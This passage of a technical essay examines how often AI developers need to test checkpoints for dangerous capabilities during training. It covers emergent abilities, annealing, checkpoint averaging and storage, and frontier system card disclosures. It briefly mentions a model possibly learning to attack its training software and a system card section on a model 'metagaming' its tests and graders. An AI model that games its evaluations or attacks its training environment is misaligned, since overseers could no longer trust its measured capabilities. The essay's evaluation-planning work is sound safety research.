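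A dangerous capability may appear more suddenly than an average score would suggest, though. Many require several skills together, so they appear only when the model learns the last one. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, built combined tasks from simpler ones, such as translating a word and then reversing its letters. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task became solvable no earlier than its parts. If an attack on a network takes five skills, and a model has four of them by day 50, it may become able to carry out the attack within hours of learning the fifth on day 70. A general coding benchmark could rise smoothly throughout those weeks, with no visible break on day 70.

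### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether abilities appear suddenly, but much of the argument is about finished models of different sizes. That year, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones did not. A chart of such results has one point for each model, and the jump might be between a model with 10 billion parameters and one with 100 billion. The chart doesn't show how long the larger model took to learn the ability, which it might have acquired over most of its training run.

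In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that all-or-nothing scoring creates many of these jumps. If a model must get all ten digits of a sum right, it earns no credit for getting nine. Steady improvement on each digit then looks like long failure followed by sudden success. Measures that give partial credit, such as the probability the model assigns to the right answer, often turn the same data into a smooth curve.

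Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) later confirmed in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* that scoring matters a great deal. They trained 255 models and found that changing how they posed and scored the questions made MMLU much more predictable. In the usual format, where the model picks a letter, training compute explained 28% of the variation in the models' error on the right answers. When the researchers scored the full text of each option along with its letter, compute explained 61%, and accuracy barely fell.

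Partial credit doesn't always help, however. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) looked at individual questions from a science exam. On about 90% of them, the probability a model assigned to the correct answer rose closely with compute. This fell to about 40% when the researchers counted only the probability assigned to the listed options. The score then also depended on the probability of the wrong options, which changed less regularly.

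In other experiments, jumps remained under gentler scoring. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) randomly reset the final attention layer and the output layer in 80 copies of a small Qwen model, then retrained each copy on a mixture that contained 10% MMLU questions. The copies fell into two groups. One scored near zero because it didn't answer in a valid format, and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The two groups also appeared when the researchers measured prediction error instead of accuracy. The experiment compared finished models, so it doesn't provide a transition width.

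The evidence for real jumps within single runs is stronger than the 2023 reply alone suggests. Chen and colleagues found that BERT's grammar scores jumped even on measures that give partial credit, and Baherwani and colleagues saw a jump in the probability assigned to the right answer. Du and colleagues found that MMLU performance on such measures also stayed flat and then began to improve, although one of them, the Brier score, improved somewhat during the flat period.

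### How smooth learning can cross a threshold quickly

Even if harsh scoring explained every jump, a developer would still have to plan for fast transitions, because some real tasks succeed only if every step does. For example, an intruder who completes 49 of the 50 steps needed to take over a network does not gain control of it.

If a model completes each step of a 50-step task with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes the whole task with probability p⁵⁰. Raising p from 90% to 99% therefore raises the model's success rate on the task from about 0.5% to about 60%.

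How quickly this happens depends on the path between those two levels. In the table, the hypothetical model goes from 90% to 99% reliability between days 40 and 80. In one version, reliability rises by the same number of percentage points every day. In the other, the error rate falls by the same proportion every day.

| Day | Per-step reliability, steady gain | Whole-task success | Per-step reliability, proportional fall in errors | Whole-task success |
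|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 90.0% | 0.5% | 90.0% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 92.3% | 1.8% | 94.4% | 5.5% |
| 60 | 94.5% | 5.9% | 96.8% | 20% |
| 70 | 96.8% | 19% | 98.2% | 41% |
| 80 | 99.0% | 61% | 99.0% | 61% |

With a steady gain, success on the whole task triples in the last 10 days and rises from 10% to 50% in about 14 days. With a proportional fall in errors, that rise takes about 21 days. Neither version assumes a sudden change inside the model.

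The number of attempts also matters. If an attacker can fail without consequence, and attempts are independent, then 100 attempts at a 0.5% success rate give about a 40% chance of at least one success. By that standard the model was already dangerous on day 40, when a test with one attempt per task would probably have recorded no successes. A threshold for a long task therefore needs to include the number of attempts allowed.

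In practice, steps are not independent. An agent that notices its mistakes can fix them, which raises its success rate. One missing skill can make every attempt fail at the same place, and then extra attempts don't help. A developer can tell these cases apart by recording where attempts fail as well as how many succeed.

### Variation between runs

A developer can't predict when a transition will happen from how narrow it is. Howe trained 30 small models that differed only in their random seed, which sets a run's random choices, such as its starting weights. The models learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400. If the hypothetical run had a similar spread around an expected date of day 50, the capability could arrive anywhere from about day 43 to day 57, so a single test on day 50 would be a poor substitute for a regular schedule.

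The spread was much wider in the Pythia runs that Baherwani and colleagues tested, where the same ability appeared at very different points in training and some of the smallest models never acquired it. All ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned a simple repetition task, and the larger models tended to learn it earlier. A developer that uses a small trial model to forecast a large one could therefore expect a capability to appear later than it does, or conclude from one unlucky trial that it won't appear at all.

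The order in which models learn skills is more consistent than when they learn them. Liu and colleagues tested open models from four families, with up to 13 billion parameters, on 91 simple tasks. They checked each model about every 20 billion tokens during the first trillion. Copying came first, and multi-step arithmetic was among the last. Between pairs of models, the rank correlation of the order averaged 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. So if earlier models learned to find software flaws shortly before they learned to exploit them, a new model's ability to find flaws is a reasonable signal to start testing more often for the ability to exploit them. The tasks in the study were much simpler than these, and 22 of the 76 combined tasks broke the expected order, so the order can be a reason to add tests to a schedule but not to remove any.

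### Reinforcement learning

Fast gains are easier to explain in reinforcement learning, where a model can learn from success only after it has succeeded at least once. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes runs in which the share of attempts that passed every check stayed flat for a long time, rose abruptly, and then quickly converged. This happened with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming puzzles and on code that simulates bouncing balls, and with a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model on another set of puzzles. In one of the Qwen runs, performance later collapsed, so testing only the final checkpoint would have missed the model's best performance.

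The plateau occurs partly because a model that rarely succeeds has few successes to learn from. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at each task. At a success rate of 0.1%, only 1.6% of tasks produce at least one success. At 1%, about 15% do, and at 10%, about 81%. Each improvement gives the model more to learn from, so progress speeds up. The developer scores the training tasks anyway, so it sees the surge there immediately, but it can't tell whether the model has also gained a related ability that it isn't scoring, such as attacking the software that runs the puzzles. A sudden rise in training success is therefore a good reason to test for dangerous capabilities straight away rather than wait for the next scheduled date.

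### How much warning a schedule can give

A safety buffer works only if the training time g between the warning level and the real threshold is at least as long as the longest exposure window. With a test every 10 days and the lag and reaction time assumed earlier, that window is 15 days.

In the 50-step example, suppose the warning level is 10% success and the threshold is 50%. If errors fall proportionally, g is about 21 days and the schedule works. If reliability rises by a steady amount, g is about 14 days, and in the worst case the developer acts a day late. For a transition that takes one day, no evaluation interval is short enough, because the lag and reaction alone take five days.

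The developer can lengthen g by choosing a warning level that the model reaches earlier. In the steady-gain version, the model succeeds at half of the 10-step tasks on about day 55, more than three weeks before it succeeds at half of the 50-step tasks. A warning based on the shorter tasks leaves enough time for the 15 days. The warning works less well if the longer tasks require a skill that the shorter ones don't.

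The best source for g is the developer's own previous run. Baherwani and colleagues found each jump with a binary search. They tested the middle checkpoint, discarded the half of the run that couldn't contain the crossing, and repeated. With 90 saved checkpoints, finding when a model reached the warning level takes at most 7 tests, and finding when it reached the threshold takes at most another 7. The method assumes that a model keeps an ability once it has it, but Howe found that the smallest Pythia model partly lost its induction heads late in training, so a few extra tests on either side of each crossing are worthwhile. The developer should also search each training stage separately, since new data or a falling learning rate can change how fast an ability develops.

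If no earlier model has had the capability, the developer has no transition to measure. It should then assume that the whole change could happen between two tests and choose an interval based on the longest exposure window it is willing to accept.

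## Testing for gains at the end of the learning-rate schedule

Near the end of pretraining, developers usually introduce new data while lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Lowering it towards zero is called annealing, or decay. Scores can rise more in these few days than in the weeks before, so a developer who tests a model just before this stage and extends the earlier trend will probably underestimate the finished model.

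### Why a lower rate raises scores

Each training step estimates which way to move the weights from one batch of text, a tiny sample of the data, so the estimate is partly wrong. At a high learning rate, these errors keep moving the weights around a good region, while at a low rate each error moves them only slightly, so they settle.

Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, compare this to a steep valley with a river at the bottom, where height is prediction error and distance travelled down the river is lasting progress. A high rate moves the model downriver quickly but also throws it up the hillsides, so its measured error stays high. When the rate falls, the model drops towards the river and the progress becomes visible. They tested this picture by blending the weights of two checkpoints in different proportions. The error dipped in the middle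 when both checkpoints came from the high-rate stage, as it would across a valley, but fell steadily from the earlier checkpoint to the later one when both came from the decay.

*MiniCPM* (Hu, Tu and colleagues, 2024) proposed the warmup-stable-decay schedule, which separates the two kinds of progress. The learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run and falls at the end. In the paper's tests on a very small model, a decay over 10% of the tokens was long enough, but one over 2.5% was too short.

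The older cosine schedule lowers the learning rate smoothly over the whole run, so its late checkpoints are already partly annealed. The 32-billion-parameter model in *Olmo 3*, for example, finished pretraining at about a tenth of its peak rate. Scores from checkpoints in a constant-rate stage understate progress more. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) found that a warmup-stable-decay run had higher error than the alternatives until its decay began, after which its error dropped rapidly and ended level with theirs.

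The Allen Institute's *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) shows that the error before annealing can be misleading. The team trained a model at four different learning rates for 300 billion tokens, then annealed each version by lowering its rate to zero. The versions trained at higher rates had more error before annealing, but annealing reduced it by more, so all four ended with almost the same error.

### Predicting the error after annealing

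Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, give a formula for a model's prediction error at any step:

L = L₀ + A × S₁^(−α) − C × S₂.

S₁ is the sum of the learning rates at all steps so far. It grows throughout training, but each further increase reduces the error by less. S₂, the annealing area, grows when the rate falls. It is the running total of m, which starts at 0 and at each step becomes 0.999 times its previous value plus the amount by which the rate has just fallen. The researchers saw the error respond to changes in the rate with a delay, so they used the factor of 0.999 to spread the effect of each cut over roughly the next thousand steps. The other four letters are constants they estimated from training runs.

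For a model with 594 million parameters, two runs of 20,000 steps gave

L = 2.628 + 0.429 × S₁^(−0.550) − 0.411 × S₂.

With these constants, the formula predicted the error in 60,000-step runs on schedules it had not been fitted to, and was off by about 0.2% on average.

A developer needs only the constants and the planned schedule to forecast the effect of a decay. Suppose this model trains for 54,000 steps at a constant learning rate of 0.0002. The table compares two options for the next 6,000 steps.

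| Point in training | S₁ | S₂ | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 54,000, before any decay | 10.8 | 0 | 2.744 |
| Step 60,000, rate still constant | 12.0 | 0 | 2.737 |
| Step 60,000, after a linear decay to zero | 11.4 | 0.167 | 2.672 |

The decay reduces the error 11 times as much as the same number of steps at the constant rate. The formula predicts that training without a decay would take about 315,000 steps to reach 2.672, but the exact number is unreliable because it is far outside the range the researchers tested. The decay adds 11% to the compute, too little to trigger a test under a rule that calls for one each time compute grows twofold or fourfold.

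The formula predicts error rather than test scores, but a small drop in error can matter a great deal for a score. On MMLU and GSM8K, where Du and colleagues' models began to improve only at an error of about 2.2, a decay from 2.24 to 2.17 could start a rise that earlier tests gave no sign of. (Error levels depend on the text and how the developer splits it into tokens, so 2.2 is not a universal threshold.)

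A small trial model may also understate the effect. Tissue and colleagues found that annealing reduced error more in larger models, although their largest had only about 1.2 billion parameters. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026), which uses the same annealing area, found that the benefit grew with model size for text but not for image captions.

### Separating the lower rate from the better data

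The formula also assumes that the training data stay the same. In practice, developers save their best data for the end of pretraining, and most published gains combine the effects of the data and the learning rate.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes annealing models on the training questions from GSM8K and MATH, a harder mathematics test, and then testing them on separate questions from the same sets. The 8-billion-parameter model improved by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, while the 405-billion-parameter model barely improved. Meta suggested that the larger model already reasoned well enough not to need training on such specific data.

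There may be a simpler reason why the larger model gained little. According to *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025), its annealing lasted only 40 million tokens, or two and a half batches, and began at 1% of the peak learning rate. The model could hardly have learned much from so few small steps, so the comparison is poor evidence that large models gain little from annealing.

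The OLMo 2 models are better evidence, because all four sizes had a substantial final stage with a falling rate and better data. Their GSM8K scores rose as follows:

| Model size | End of pretraining | After mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 3.3 | 43.8 |
| 7 billion | 24.1 | 67.5 |
| 13 billion | 37.3 | 75.1 |
| 32 billion | 56.2 | 78.8 |

The largest model gained less on GSM8K than the others but still improved by more than 22 points. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the final stage added 50 billion tokens to the 4 trillion already used in training. The same share of the hypothetical run would take about 30 hours, so the whole gain could occur between two tests 10 days apart. GSM8K is an extreme case, since the team wrote some of the data specifically to improve that score. Across ten benchmarks, the average rose from 53.0 to 62.9 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 66.3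 to 73.3 for the largest.

To separate the two causes, the team took one 7-billion-parameter checkpoint and annealed copies of it on different data, each for 50 billion tokens.

| Further training | Multiple-choice average | MMLU | GSM8K sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 59.8 | 28.5 |
| Falling rate, same data | 74.0 | 61.8 | 27.0 |
| Falling rate, better web and reference text | 75.2 | 63.1 | 28.5 |
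| Falling rate, better text, mathematics and instructions | 75.7 | 63.1 | 46.5 |

The lower rate accounted for most of the improvement on multiple-choice questions and none of the improvement in mathematics. The GSM8K sample had 200 questions, so the drop of 1.5 points is only three answers. The checkpoint came from late in a cosine schedule, when the rate was below a fifth of its peak. The lower rate alone would probably have helped more in a run with a constant rate.

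Hu and colleagues made a similar comparison but measured the results after fine-tuning. Their 2.4-billion-parameter model scored 27.7 on GSM8K when the decay used ordinary data and 42.3 when it also included high-quality text and fine-tuning examples. For their 1.2-billion-parameter model, adding these data improved most scores but lowered the GSM8K score from 34.2 to 31.8.

A developer can't measure the two effects separately and add them up, because each depends on the other. In the *Index SLM Technical Report*, adding curated data over the last 10% of training gave the best result under warmup-stable-decay but slightly hurt the cosine run, perhaps because the rate was already too low for the model to adapt. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports over 250 runs on this interaction, with models of up to 3 billion parameters. In all 19 of its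 comparisons of decay lengths, the error on the new data was lowest when the rate stayed high at first and fell only over the last 10% to 40% of the period with new data.

These results matter for safety tests because the data used at the end of training often contain a lot of code and agent tasks. A model might improve at general knowledge questions as the learning rate falls, but learn to attack networks only from the new data. To estimate the finished model's abilities, the developer has to account for both the falling rate and the change in data.

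### Annealing a copy

The most direct way to see what annealing would do to a checkpoint is to try it on a copy:

1. Copy the weights and optimizer state of a checkpoint from the constant-rate stage.
2. Train the copy further while lowering the rate to zero, preferably on the data planned for the end of the run.
3. Test the annealed copy for dangerous capabilities.
4. Continue the main run from the original checkpoint at the high rate.

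Developers already use such branches for other purposes. Meta judged new datasets by annealing a half-trained, 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model over 40 billion tokens. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens, with branches from checkpoints 5,000 to 10,000 steps apart. The researchers annealed each branch over 5 billion tokens, or 2.5% of the run, then fine-tuned it on mathematics and trained it with reinforcement learning. A safety team could do the same to test a model much closer to the finished one, though this would take extra compute.

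For the hypothetical run, the cost of the annealing depends on its length:

| Length of branch | Tokens | Cost | Time on all 14,000 chips | Time on 1,400 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the run | 2 trillion | $4.2 million | 5 days | 50 days |
| 0.5% of the run | 200 billion | $420,000 | 12 hours | 5 days |

The time a branch takes matters as much as the money. If the developer uses the main cluster, training has to stop while the branch runs. If it rents 1,400 other chips for the short branch, the evaluation lag grows from 4 days to 9, and the longest exposure window grows from 15 days to 20. A 5% branch on 1,400 chips would take half as long as the run itself, which is too long to be useful as a warning.

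The short branch may be too short. The MiniCPM result suggests that even 2.5% is too little, but that experiment used a tiny model and a short run, so 2.5% was very few steps. In the formula of Tissue and colleagues, the benefit of annealing depends on the number of steps. A linear decay over 300 steps achieves 14% of the largest possible annealing area, compared with 83% over 6,000 steps and 98% over 60,000. With batches of 34 million tokens, like those in *K2-Horizon*, the 0.5% branch would have about 5,900 steps and the 5% branch 59,000. The short branch would then get about 85% of the long one's benefit from annealing with a tenth of the steps. This assumes that the factor of 0.999 holds for a far larger model and batch. A developer could check by running one long branch and comparing it with a short one from the same checkpoint.

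A branch from day 50 leaves out what the model will learn from ordinary training between days 50 and 100. It's still the right test of what a thief could do with the day-50 checkpoint, since the thief could also spend $420,000 to anneal it. The annealed copy may be more dangerous than the original, so the developer should protect it at least as carefully as the original.

The branch predicts the finished model less well if it leaves out the data used in the last phase. A branch of OLMo 2 on ordinary data would have missed the entire gain in mathematics. The last phase may also include more than one decay. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), mid-training began by raising the learning rate from zero to 5% of its pretraining peak. The model then trained on 850 billion tokens as the rate fell, and the developer repeated the process with 100 billion tokens of longer documents. A branch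 with one short decay would imitate this schedule poorly.

Fine-tuning can also change which checkpoint looks best. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models pretrained without learning-rate decay perform better after fine-tuning. A checkpoint that scores low after annealing might therefore score higher if it is fine-tuned without annealing.

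The developer might be able to recover some of the cost by continuing the main run from the annealed copy, with the learning rate raised again, instead of going back to the original. Wen and colleagues tried this on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters and got lower error for the same compute than when they threw the annealed copies away. It might not work as well in an $84 million run, so the developer should try it on a smaller run first.

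### Averaging recent checkpoints

Averaging the weights of several recent checkpoints, which developers call merging, takes much less compute. If the checkpoints lie on different sides of the valley, their average should lie closer to the river. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025), by ByteDance, explains this mathematically. Near the best weights, the extra error grows roughly with the square of the distance from them. If ten checkpoints deviate from the best weights by similar amounts in unrelated directions, averaging them cuts the extra error to about a tenth.

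Averaging also resembles a decay more literally, because later updates count for less, as they would with a falling learning rate. Each checkpoint contains all the updates made before it. In an equal average of ten checkpoints, the updates made between the first and second are in nine of the ten, so they count for 90%. The updates made between the ninth and tenth are in only one, so they count for 10%. The match is only approximate, because the algorithm calculated those updates while the model's weights were still fluctuating. *WSM* (2025) develops this connection into a method for converting decay schedules into averaging coefficients.

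The procedure takes three steps:

1. Keep about ten evenly spaced checkpoints from the constant-rate stage.
2. Average each weight across them.
3. Test the averaged model alongside the latest ordinary checkpoint.

For the hypothetical model, this means adding up 20 trillion numbers, which is less arithmetic than the cluster does in a ten-thousandth of a second. Reading and writing the files takes longer, but the time is still negligible compared with running a branch.

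ByteDance found that averaging checkpoints raised one model's score on HumanEval, a Python programming test, from 31.1 to 36.6 and a larger model's from 54.3 to 61.6. The company also compared averaging with annealing. It took a model with 13 billion total parameters that had trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and trained two copies on another 250 billion, one at a constant learning rate and one with a decaying rate. Averages of the constant-rate checkpoints scored higher than the annealed copy early in the decay and about the same later.

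*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that NVIDIA used the method in a much longer run of 25 trillion tokens. During the constant-rate stage, averaged checkpoints scored 2 to 4 points higher than ordinary ones across 12 benchmarks. The company estimated that averaging could replace four annealed branches totalling 4 trillion tokens, or 16% of the run's compute. It reported the best of three averages each time, which makes the method look slightly better than it is.

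NVIDIA's results also suggest that averaging checkpoints approximates short decays better than long ones. On a smaller model, averaged checkpoints outperformed a real decay of about 500 billion tokens, but not decays of 1 trillion or 1.5 trillion. In the main run, the real decay lasted 5 trillion tokens, and by the end the ordinary checkpoints had caught up with the averaged ones.

Equal weights seem to be good enough for averaging checkpoints. *Extra-Merge* (2026) reports lower and steadier error with an equal average than with one that favours recent checkpoints. ByteDance found that favouring recent checkpoints helped early in training but made little difference later. Averaging also reduces checkpoint noise, the variation in scores between neighbouring checkpoints. *MaP* (2025) reports this effect from merging four to eight checkpoints at a time.

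The spacing between checkpoints needs more care. ByteDance's best results came from checkpoints about 8 billion tokens apart for the model with 13 billion total parameters and about 80 billion apart for one with 100 billion. At 80 billion tokens, the developer of the hypothetical model would keep a copy about every five hours, and ten copies would cover just under two days. The best spacing for a model this large might be even wider. If the developer kept one copy a day, the ten checkpoints being averaged would have a mean age of 4.5 days.

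That delay is a problem if a capability appears suddenly. If the model learned a skill in the last few hours, only one or two of the ten copies have it and the average may not, so the latest ordinary checkpoint needs its own test. Averaging can also make the model worse when the weights are changing quickly. At 204 billion tokens, ByteDance's averages of checkpoints 16 billion or more tokens apart were worse than the latest checkpoint alone. The same could happen after a switch to new data, so it would be safer to wait until all the copies being averaged were saved after the switch.

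Averaging checkpoints adds little once the actual learning-rate decay is well under way, because the checkpoints are already close together. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that several ways of averaging checkpoints from the annealing phase produced no decisive improvement in capability.

The most serious limitation is that an averaged model can't reflect data it hasn't been trained on. If the final data will teach the model to exploit software flaws, averages from the constant-rate stage may not reveal this. A developer could estimate the gap by occasionally training a branch on the final data. Suppose an averaged model succeeds on 20% of hacking tasks, and a branch from the same point in training succeeds on 35%. Until the next branch, the developer should assume that averages understate the finished model's success rate by at least 15 percentage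 points, and lower the warning level for averaged models by the same amount.

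## Deciding which checkpoints to save

Developers need saved checkpoints to average ten of them, anneal a copy or search back for when the model crossed a threshold. But they time most saves for crash recovery and soon delete them, so they have to decide separately which ones to keep for testing.

### How often to save for recovery

The chips in a large run work in sync, so one failed chip can force the whole job to restart. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of pretraining, or one every 3.1 hours, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. About 78% of them came from confirmed or suspected hardware problems. After a crash, the developer reloads the latest checkpoint and repeats any training done since it was saved.

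Saving rarely means repeating a lot of work, while saving often means stopping the chips a lot. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, derive the best compromise in a few lines. Let c be the time between saves, s the time that training stops for each save, F the average time between failures and r the time a restart takes. Between one failure and the next, the developer makes F/c saves, which cost s each. The failure comes, on average, halfway between two saves and destroys c/2 of work. The time lost per failure is therefore

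(F/c) × s + c/2 + r.

A longer c shrinks the first term and increases the second. The total is smallest where its derivative, −Fs/c² + 1/2, equals zero, which gives

c = √(2 × s × F).

J. W. Young published this formula in 1974. *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) recounts that J. T. Daly later refined it to include the recovery time. Engineers now call it the Young–Daly rule. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) gives the intuition behind the rule, which is that at the best interval, the developer loses as much time to saving as to repeated work.

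For Llama 3, F was about 186 minutes. If each save stops training for one minute, the rule gives √(2 × 1 × 186), or about 19 minutes. Daly's version, which *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013) writes as √(2s(F + r)) + s when r includes the time to reboot, gives 21 minutes for a ten-minute restart. The length of the pause matters much more:

| Pause per save | Best interval | Time lost to saving and repeated work |
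|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2.5 minutes | 1.3% |
| 10 seconds | 8 minutes | 4% |
| 1 minute | 19 minutes | 10% |
| 5 minutes | 43 minutes | 23% |

Meta reported that more than 90% of the elapsed time went to useful training, so its pauses to save checkpoints were probably shorter than a minute. Developers shorten these pauses by copying the model into the servers' ordinary memory, resuming training, and writing the files to disk in the background. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) describes such a system at DeepSeek, which typically saves every five minutes and writes each checkpoint in seconds.

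F depends on the cluster. In theory, it is inversely proportional to the number of machines. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure of 7.9 hours for a job on 1,024 chips, which would imply about 30 minutes for Llama 3's 16,384, a sixth of what Meta actually experienced. A developer should therefore measure its own failure rate. A rough estimate is enough, because doubling the interval from its best value increases the time lost to saving and repeated work by only a quarter.

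The hypothetical run uses slightly fewer chips than Llama 3 did. At the same failure rate per chip, it would crash about every 3.6 hours. If each save paused training for one minute, the developer would save a checkpoint every 21 minutes, or about 6,900 times in 100 days, compared with ten scheduled tests.

### What the copies take up

A full checkpoint of the hypothetical model needs about 14 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight the chips compute with, 4 for a more precise master copy, and 4 for each of the optimizer's two running averages. For all 2 trillion parameters, including those that are inactive for any given token, this comes to 28 terabytes. The working weights alone take 4 terabytes.

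Keeping all 6,900 full checkpoints would take about 193 petabytes. Meta's entire storage system for Llama 3 pretraining could hold 240 petabytes across 7,500 servers. Smaller teams run out of room sooner. *Compass* (2024) trained a language model for South-east Asia and saved a checkpoint every 1,500 steps. The checkpoints would have filled the local disks, so the team moved them to remote storage and deleted the local copies.

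Many saves never reach long-term storage. Google's PaLM team took snapshots in memory every 10 minutes and made full saves less often, according to *GoCkpt* (2025). *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) describes systems that spread checkpoints over several tiers of storage and keep the ones most likely to be needed for a restart in the fastest memory. The next save can overwrite a checkpoint held in memory, so developers have to move it to disk if they want to test it later.

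Even recovery requires keeping more than one checkpoint. Saxena and colleagues point out that an error can go unnoticed until after the next save, in which case the newest checkpoint already contains it. The K2 Team's longest rollback went back about 17 saves.

Deleting older checkpoints can make a later safety question very expensive to answer, even though it makes sense for recovery. Suppose the developer wants to test the model as it was on day 63, and the nearest full checkpoint is from day 60. Recreating the day 63 model would take three days of training and cost $2.5 million, while storing its weights would have cost $80 a month, assuming a price of $20 per terabyte per month. The developer would also need to use the same data in the same order, and small numerical differences could still make the result diverge from the original.

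The weights alone are enough to test the model, either directly or after fine-tuning. They are a poor starting point for an annealed branch because the optimizer would have to rebuild its running averages from scratch.

### What open projects keep and test

Pythia's developers released their checkpoints for research. *Pythia* (2023) explains that no existing set of models combined intermediate checkpoints, the same data order for every model, and a record of the exact text each model had seen by each checkpoint. That record would also help in a safety investigation, because a developer could look up what the model was trained on between the last checkpoint without a capability and the first one with it. PolyPythias, a follow-up project, trained the five smallest sizes nine more times each so that researchers could also compare runs that differ only in their random seed.

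Later projects vary widely in how many checkpoints they release. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) compares several, including LLM360's Amber and Hugging Face's SmolLM3. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives the spacing for Olmo 3 and for Apertus, a Swiss model. The last column of the table below scales each project's spacing to the same share of the hypothetical run.

| Model | Copies from pretraining | Tokens between copies | Same share of a 100-day run |
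|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | About 1,400 | 4.2 billion | 1.7 hours |
| Amber | 360 | 3.5 billion | 7 hours |
| Pythia | 154 | 2.1 billion | 17 hours |
| SmolLM3 | About 120 | 94 billion | 20 hours |
| K2 Team's largest model | About 90 | 170 billion | 27 hours |
| Apertus, 8 billion parameters | About 70 | 210 billion | 34 hours |

Researchers test only a few of the checkpoints they save. The persona study used 17 checkpoints of Olmo 3 and 15 of Apertus, and Liu and colleagues used about 20 per model. The untested checkpoints are still useful, because a researcher who finds a jump between two tested checkpoints can go back and test the ones in between.

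Some recent open projects focus on checkpoints from different stages of training. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model with 16 billion total parameters, promises checkpoints from every major stage, from pretraining through to reinforcement learning. A checkpoint from the end of each stage can show which stage produced an ability, but finding the day the ability appeared requires checkpoints from within the stage.

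### Where to place the copies

Pythia's developers spaced the early checkpoints logarithmically and the later ones evenly. According to *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026), they saved at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps to 143,000.

Logarithmic spacing suits research on how a model first learns language, when a few hundred steps can change a great deal. Olmo 3 has no checkpoint between steps 0 and 1,000, a gap of 4.2 billion tokens. Induction heads, which let a model copy earlier phrases, could be well into forming by the end of that gap. The gap hardly matters for dangerous capabilities, because a model this early in training can't do anything as complex as attacking a network.

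Continuing to double until the end would be a serious mistake in a safety schedule. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) used 20 Pythia checkpoints, spaced almost entirely this way. Eleven came from the first 0.4% of training, while the gap between steps 64,000 and 128,000 covered 45% of it. That was reasonable for a study of word prediction. In the hypothetical run, the same spacing would leave 45 days late in training with no checkpoint to test. A rule based on compute multiples has the same weakness.

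*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses a better pattern for a run with several stages. For Olmo 3, the researchers chose checkpoints at doubling intervals from the start of pretraining and closely spaced checkpoints at the end of pretraining. They started again with short intervals when the second stage introduced new data, and did the same for the third stage. A safety team could skip the very early checkpoints and keep the rest of the pattern, but save more checkpoints in the second half of pretraining.

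A saved checkpoint is useful only if it works and is labeled correctly. The study of training dynamics notes a defective checkpoint for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and missing logs for that model's first 2,000 steps. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) found a possible mismatch between the 2.8-billion-parameter model's checkpoints and the order of its training data, and left that model out of its results. The released version of a model may also not be its last checkpoint. In *Reversible Foundations* (2026), the developers of a 120-billion-parameter model trained it to step 5,184 but released the checkpoint from step 5,161. A developer should load each archived checkpoint soon after saving it, run a short test, and record the step number with the result.

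### What frontier developers disclose

Anthropic writes in its *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026) that it generally evaluates several snapshots throughout training and bases its final decision on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. It ran some biology tests on an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, which had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, because refusals would have lowered the scores. Earlier that year, it tested several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 with refusal training and several without.

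A reader of the Mythos 5.1 card can't reconstruct the checkpoint schedule. In the sections on risk assessment and biological testing, Anthropic doesn't give the number of snapshots, their dates, the training between them or the scores that make up the trend. It also doesn't say whether any snapshots came from pretraining. Anthropic calls the earlier snapshot used in biology exercises "representative" of the final model, but outsiders can't check that without a date or a comparison of scores.

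The card is a little more specific about other kinds of testing. Anthropic tested the model's alignment continuously during post-training, the stages after pretraining. In those stages it also asked checkpoints the same 41 questions "at regular intervals" to learn how the model viewed its own situation. Since Anthropic already tests checkpoints on a schedule, it could presumably publish the dates of its capability tests, though it might consider some of the details commercially sensitive.

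OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups its biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement evaluations under headings for capability levels, such as High and Critical. None of these headings is for tests at successive points in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "metagaming" in training, but it covers how the model reasons about its tests and graders, not when it gained a dangerous capability.

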